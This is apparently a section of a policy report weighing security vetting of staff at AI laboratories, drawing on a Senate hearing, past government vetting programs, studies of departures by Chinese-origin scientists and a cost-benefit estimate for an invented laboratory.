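Congress is now considering citizenship rules for scientists. In February 2025 a Senate committee questioned three former officials about researchers from China and other "countries of risk" at the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. In the hearing transcript, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, 2025), Senator Tom Cotton said that about 8,000 of the 40,000 foreign visitors in a year were Chinese and Russian scientists. Not all of them were staff, so the figure is a poor guide to how many current staff a ban would remove.

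Paul Dabbar, who ran the department's science programs during the first Trump administration, described an earlier and narrower change at the hearing. He testified that when he arrived, laboratory researchers could legally hold a second job with the Chinese government. The department then barred its laboratory staff from foreign talent programs, through which China pays scientists abroad to share their expertise. Dabbar said the department found "many, many people working for China", including some on joint nuclear weapons work, but he gave no number. If his account is right, a rule about outside employment exposed a serious problem among existing staff without excluding anyone for where they were born.

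Dabbar and several senators wanted to go further. Under the existing system, an official approves each person from a country of risk. Dabbar complained that this power had passed from senior officials to individual laboratories, and said he had heard that an ordinary employee could recommend a visitor and perhaps approve the visit. He wanted to bar citizens of adversary countries unless a senior official granted a waiver.

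In December 2024, Congress barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the nonpublic areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, starting in April 2025 and with waivers allowed. A broader provision, section 436 of an intelligence bill, would have covered all the national laboratories. It passed the Senate Intelligence Committee 17–0, but the final defense bill omitted it because the then chairman of the energy committee opposed it. Senator Tom Cotton promised to reintroduce it.

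#### Whether waivers would protect incumbents

A waiver is meant to keep a valuable researcher whom a ban would remove, but it is useful only if officials can handle the number of cases. Dabbar wanted the department's under secretaries to make these decisions without delegating them. If all 8,000 people in Cotton's count needed a decision within a year, the under secretaries would have to decide 32 cases every working day. They would either approve cases in batches, which would defeat the purpose, or let most people's access lapse. A rule limited to long-term staff would be easier to administer.

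The arguments for a ban concerned the pressure that Chinese scientists could face. Mike Lee, the committee's chairman, stressed that Chinese law can compel citizens to hand over information. Anna Puglisi, a former counterintelligence officer for East Asia, agreed that Chinese scientists in American laboratories face immense pressure. But she warned against both "closing our eyes" and "closing our doors", because shutting these scientists out would deprive the country of talent it needs. She suggested a kind of pre-check that would give faster approval to researchers who accept clear rules.

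Geraldine Richmond, who held a similar post to Dabbar's under President Biden, testified that 60% of doctoral-level computer scientists and mathematicians working in the United States were born abroad. The department had laid off 1,800 people the week before, some with high-level clearances, and Senator Martin Heinrich argued that sudden financial trouble made them obvious targets for foreign recruiters. A ban that ended thousands of careers at once could create the same risk.

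Supporters of a ban had many examples of technology that reached China, but no estimate of how much of it a citizenship rule would have stopped. Heinrich objected that senators normally discuss these matters in classified sessions, so better evidence may exist out of public view.

### Comparing the cases

| Program | Who was covered | Legal basis | What happened to people already at work | Appeal |
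|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Staff and contractors with access to restricted data | Statute | Kept access during reinvestigation | Hearings and, from 1948, a national review board |
| Energy Department polygraphs | Sensitive jobs, up to about 20,000 people | Regulation and statute | Had to take the test to keep sensitive work | No action on a failed test alone |
| Biological laboratories | Anyone with access to listed pathogens | Statute | Provisional access while the FBI caught up | Written appeal |
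| JPL | Nearly all staff | Presidential directive and contract change | One deadline for everyone | Court challenge before the checks took effect |
| Airport screeners | All screeners | Statute | One year to become a citizen | None based on individual merit |
| Foreign scientists at weapons laboratories | Citizens of four countries | Statute | Barred from April 2025 unless granted a waiver | Waiver at officials' discretion |

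The choice of whom to vet strongly affected how much resistance a program met. Scientists at JPL and the weapons laboratories could reasonably argue that the government was checking people who posed little danger, or testing people it had already investigated thoroughly. The biological program was easier to defend because it covered only people who worked with dangerous material, and a microbiologist who objected could switch to harmless bacteria. That option can draw researchers away from the work, which may partly explain the turnover figures. For an AI company, this is another reason to rate assets before jobs.

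A legal mandate helped these programs survive, but it didn't end every dispute over them. Congress backed the polygraphs, but the department still abandoned most of them. The JPL checks had no specific statute behind them, and an appeals court blocked them for years. A company acting on its own has a weaker mandate than NASA had. It can't tell staff that the law requires the checks, so it has to persuade them that the checks make sense.

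The two largest programs that vetted people individually, one for atomic work and one for biological work, let existing staff keep working while their checks were pending, because the FBI couldn't investigate everyone before the law took effect. Neither program seems to have published evidence that this provisional access led to a theft, though neither was well placed to detect one. JPL instead set a single deadline, which gave all the objectors the same date to organize by and created an emergency for the court to respond to.

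Appeals worked best where reviewers had judged people individually. At the Commission's regional office, 28 of the 46 people who got a decision after a hearing won, so the first reviewers had been wrong, or at least too cautious, in most of these cases. Screeners excluded by a citizenship rule had almost nothing to contest, and their supervisors' support would not have changed the result.

None of these programs appears to have measured how many thefts it prevented. Even good records wouldn't show how many spies were deterred, and the Commission couldn't even count its missing documents in 1947. Dias and colleagues could use public papers and grants to estimate how much the biological rules hindered research, but they had no comparable data on attacks the rules may have prevented. After nearly 80 years of vetting scientists who were already at work, the government has much better evidence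 of the burdens of vetting than of its security benefits.

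## How many people leave, and who

No AI company has published a count of the researchers it lost by vetting them, and most past government programs didn't keep one. Some employees resign over the check, and the company removes others because of what it finds. Some stay but turn down sensitive work, such as a transfer to the team that guards the model weights, and some outsiders, such as new graduates, take other jobs without applying. Personnel records show only the resignations and removals, and people rarely give their real reason for resigning.

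### Who could leave, and how easily

American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. CSET combined three lists of the top 100 AI researchers in the United States, one ranked by papers, one by citations and one by a mix of both, and got 217 names. Of these, 70% were born or educated abroad, including 50 people from China and 14 from India. The combined list is a weak guide to a laboratory's staff, because it covers work from 2010 to 2021, most people on it were late in their careers or retired, and about three-quarters held university posts.

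Conference papers provide more recent data. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that in a sample of papers from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 27% of the researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China and 31% in the United States. The Economist analyzed the December 2025 meeting and found the two shares equal, at roughly 35%. Companies don't publish such figures for their staff. The Economist found that 15% of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, but the list included marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers may be higher.

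AI researchers can change employers easily. California doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can move directly to a rival laboratory as long as they take no trade secrets. Unvested shares give researchers a reason to stay, but a rival that badly wants someone can replace those shares. A stock market listing makes leaving easier still, because employees can sell the shares they already own once the usual waiting period ends. Researchers with several million dollars saved can more easily risk their jobs by objecting to a vetting questionnaire.

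Researchers on work visas are less free to leave because a new employer must sponsor them, and they usually have at most 60 days to find one after losing a job. They are therefore probably less likely than citizens to resign in protest, but more likely to leave the country if the company dismisses them.

### What suspicion did to scientists with ties to China

The best evidence on how scientists react to suspicion comes from American universities. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of many academics. Also in 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began asking universities about scientists who had not disclosed foreign funding.

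For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Professional associations sent the survey to their members, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues warn that the results probably exaggerate the harm.

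They also tracked actual moves by looking for scientists with Chinese surnames who began publishing at a US institution and later published only from abroad. In the final version of the study, departures to all countries rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, with a 75% increase after the Initiative began, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?* The 2022 version gives yearly figures for moves to China alone.

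| Field | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Engineering and computer science | 110 | 196 | 298 |
| Mathematics and physical science | 279 | 416 | 639 |
| Life science | 294 | 393 | 478 |
| Social sciences and others | 32 | 57 | 75 |
| Total | 715 | 1,062 | 1,490 |

The total grew by 49% in the three years before the Initiative took effect and by 40% in the three years after. It is hard to tell from these figures how many people the Initiative drove out, because departures were already rising fast as Chinese universities offered more money and better jobs. Pandemic travel restrictions may also have kept some people in the United States who would otherwise have left.

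A comparison group helps separate the effect of suspicion from other influences. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had published with a colleague in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked with other foreign colleagues but none in China. After 2018, the scientists with colleagues in China published about 2% fewer medical and biological papers than expected from the comparison group, and citations to those papers were about 10% lower. The drop in citations could mean the work got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite it.

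By July 2021 the known NIH cases involved only 214 scientists, yet output fell at most universities. The fall was no larger at universities with publicized cases, so the investigations affected many people who were not investigated. Jia and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that more of these scientists left the country, and the number who moved was small. In 12 interviews, scientists mostly said they were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, and several had changed their research direction.

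*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of fields. It matched 6,926 US scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked only with other countries. By the end of 2021, 92% of those with Chinese colleagues were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. Scientists counted as gone after three years without a paper, so someone who joined an AI company that doesn't publish its research would also count as gone. Those with Chinese colleagues also received 17.5% less federal funding a year and were more likely to switch topics. Switching protected some scientists' funding, but not that of scientists of Asian descent, junior scientists or those in the most politically sensitive fields.

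AI researchers seem to have been at least as likely to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers from the 2019 conference sample who were then at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. That is close to the historical rate of about 90% for Chinese researchers who came for a doctorate. But one of the few who left, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models now compete with American ones.

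Most of the people Xie and colleagues surveyed had thought about leaving the country, but only a very small share of Chinese-American scientists had returned to China. Suspicion also seems to have affected scientists who stayed. Jia and colleagues found that they received fewer citations, and Li and colleagues found that they were more likely to switch topics. An AI company that watches only its resignation rate could therefore miss much of the damage. It should also track how often staff turn down transfers into the top tiers and how long those jobs stay empty.

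### People who never apply

A company can't count the people it deters from applying, but fewer Chinese researchers seem to be coming to the United States at all. The Economist found that 68% of the 2025 conference authors with a first degree from China had stayed there, up from about a third in 2019. ICAS's *Coming Home* cites a survey in which students were roughly split between staying in the United States and returning to China. A decade earlier, 87% of new Chinese PhD graduates had planned to stay, though the two surveys may have covered different kinds of students.

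Vetting at AI companies is too new to have caused most of this. Chinese recruitment programs offer large salaries, and American visas have become less certain. Institutions also turn people away because they expect trouble. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China. A laboratory that pays millions can probably still fill its jobs, but it may not get the people it most wants.

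### Why routine vetting might do less harm, or more

Fear of prosecution probably affected university scientists more than an ordinary vetting program would affect AI researchers. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was arrested in January 2021, lost his laboratory and waited a year for prosecutors to drop every charge. An employer can fire a researcher but can't imprison one. The university scientists also had more to explain, because many had worked openly with Chinese institutions for years before the government began to treat those ties as suspicious. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 65% of the respondents who felt unsafe cited anti-Asian hate and violence, which a company's vetting program doesn't cause.

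There are also reasons to expect vetting to drive out more people. The China Initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists, but a company's program covers everyone in a tier. A professor who feared scrutiny could stop applying for federal grants and keep a tenured job, while a weight custodian who refuses the questionnaire loses the work they were hired to do. AI researchers can also find another employer much faster than most professors.

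Of the 445 scientists who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. A long questionnaire about ten years of travel and foreign contacts could easily provoke the same fear. A company could extend the grace period for declaring old side jobs to cover honest mistakes on the questionnaire.

Doing this from the start would be better than softening a harsh program later. Junming Huang, who worked on the survey, told Physics World that attitudes took a year to change after the Initiative began and would take longer to change after it ended (*Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*).

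### Qian Xuesen

People who warn against driving out foreign scientists often cite Qian Xuesen. He came to the United States from China in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and became one of the country's leading rocket scientists. At the end of the Second World War, the US military sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers. In June 1950 the government withdrew his clearance because it believed he had been a Communist in the 1930s, which he denied.

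Qian soon announced that he would return to China. Officials seized his papers, detained him for about two weeks and then restricted his movements for five years, hoping his knowledge would go out of date. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. In 1955 the United States let him go during talks over Americans held in China. He then led China's missile program, which launched a nuclear-armed missile in 1966, and had a central role in the space program that put the country's first satellite into orbit in 1970.

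The case shows that removing a trusted expert can help a rival far more than leaving him in place might have, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Qian is famous because his later work mattered, while scientists who lost their clearances and went into teaching are mostly forgotten. Nobody knows how much he sped up the Chinese program, since the Soviet Union supplied missiles and advisers until 1960 and other scientists had also returned from abroad.

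Modern evidence on returning researchers is mixed. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an analysis of 356 researchers behind the main papers of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The 80 who had worked or studied at a US institution were the most cited, and most of them are now in China. But of the 271 whose careers could be traced, 145 had never held a post outside China, so the company would have had plenty of talent without those 80. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) argue in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* that the United States may lose less when scientists return to China than many people imagine.

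AI laboratories have one reason to worry more about departures than the rocket engineers did. The US government held Qian for five years while his knowledge became dated, but an AI researcher who resigns today can start at a foreign rival within weeks, knowing which recent experiments failed.

### When vetting pays for itself

The invented laboratory can estimate how many departures it could afford. Suppose it vets the 300 people in its top two tiers. In a given year, the program pays for itself if

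chance of a serious theft × share of thefts prevented × loss per theft

is greater than

people vetted × extra departure rate × cost per departure + running cost.

Extra departures are those that wouldn't have happened without vetting, including wrongful removals. The running cost is the pay of the laboratory's ten investigators. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports that most counterintelligence jobs at AI firms pay $200,000 to $500,000, so ten people at $350,000 each cost $3.5 million. The high running cost of $12 million is roughly what the 33 people Anthropic hired for such work in 2026 would cost at the same rate. All the other inputs are guesses.

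With the middle values, vetting prevents $50 million in expected losses and costs $30.5 million, for a net gain of $19.5 million a year. The last two columns show the result when one input changes and the rest stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Net result at low (millions) | Net result at high (millions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loss per theft | $0.5 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | −$28 | +$469.5 |
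| Yearly chance of a serious theft | 0.5% | 5% | 20% | −$25.5 | +$169.5 |
| Share of thefts prevented | 1% | 10% | 30% | −$25.5 | +$119.5 |
| Cost per departure | $1 million | $3 million | $15 million | +$37.5 | −$88.5 |
| Extra departure rate | 1% | 3% | 10% | +$37.5 | −$43.5 |
| Running cost | $2 million | $3.5 million | $12 million | +$21 | +$11 |

The loss per theft is the main source of uncertainty in the result, because nobody knows even roughly how large it is. A stolen model might lose most of its value within months as better ones appear, or it might let a rival catch up in a race worth hundreds of billions of dollars. At $10 billion per theft, the program is worthwhile with up to 15 extra departures a year. At $1 billion, a single extra departure makes it a net loss. At $100 billion, the formula gives a net benefit even if more than half of the 300 people leave, but it breaks down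 at that point because the remaining staff couldn't do the work.

The middle estimate of departures, 3% or nine people a year, may be too high. Li and colleagues found a three-percentage-point gap that opened over about three years. If the same gap applied to the 100 people of Chinese origin in these tiers, the laboratory would lose about one more of them a year. Nobody has measured how many of their colleagues would object. A company that phases in vetting by tier could find out by comparing resignations in tiers where vetting has begun with those in tiers where it hasn't.

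Most of the gain comes from the 60 weight custodians. If half of the prevented loss comes from them, vetting them alone yields a net gain of $18.9 million. Vetting the other 240 adds only $0.6 million, so a slightly higher departure rate among them would turn that gain into a loss.

The formula also leaves out the knowledge that departing staff take with them. If one of the nine joined a foreign rival and explained training methods worth just $20 million to the laboratory, the net gain would disappear. But if people leave only in the first year and the company keeps preventing thefts after that, the program looks much better over five years than over one. A government would also count damage to national security, which doesn't appear in a company's accounts.

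### Shared rules and welcome departures

Supporters of vetting argue that researchers would have little reason to switch laboratories if every laboratory had the same rules. This is probably right about moves between the big companies, and it is a good reason for a common standard. Without one, the first laboratory to vet its staff may lose people to competitors with weaker security, where what they know would be easier to steal. Companies that privately agree on employment terms risk violating antitrust law, so a public standard or a statute would be safer.

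Even under shared rules, a researcher can go to a university, found a startup that the rules don't cover, retire on their shares or move abroad. Fewer people would leave, but a larger share of those who did might go abroad. At the values used above, four departures, two of them to foreign rivals, cost the invented laboratory $52 million, compared with $47 million for nine departures, one of them to a foreign rival.

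Some of those who leave may be the people the program was meant to find. A thief who resigns before the interview stops stealing, and the company should count that as a benefit. But thieves are so rare that they would make up very few of the departures. If one in 1,000 employees is a thief, and 60% of thieves resign over vetting compared with 3% of other employees, only about 2% of the people who leave would be thieves.

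The argument is stronger for people with conflicts of interest, who are probably much more common than thieves. A researcher with an undisclosed paid job at a competitor may prefer to resign rather than declare it, and the company is better off without them. The company could get much of that benefit with less resentment by banning conflicting outside work and asking everyone to declare any they have, as the Energy Department did when it barred its laboratory staff from foreign talent programs.
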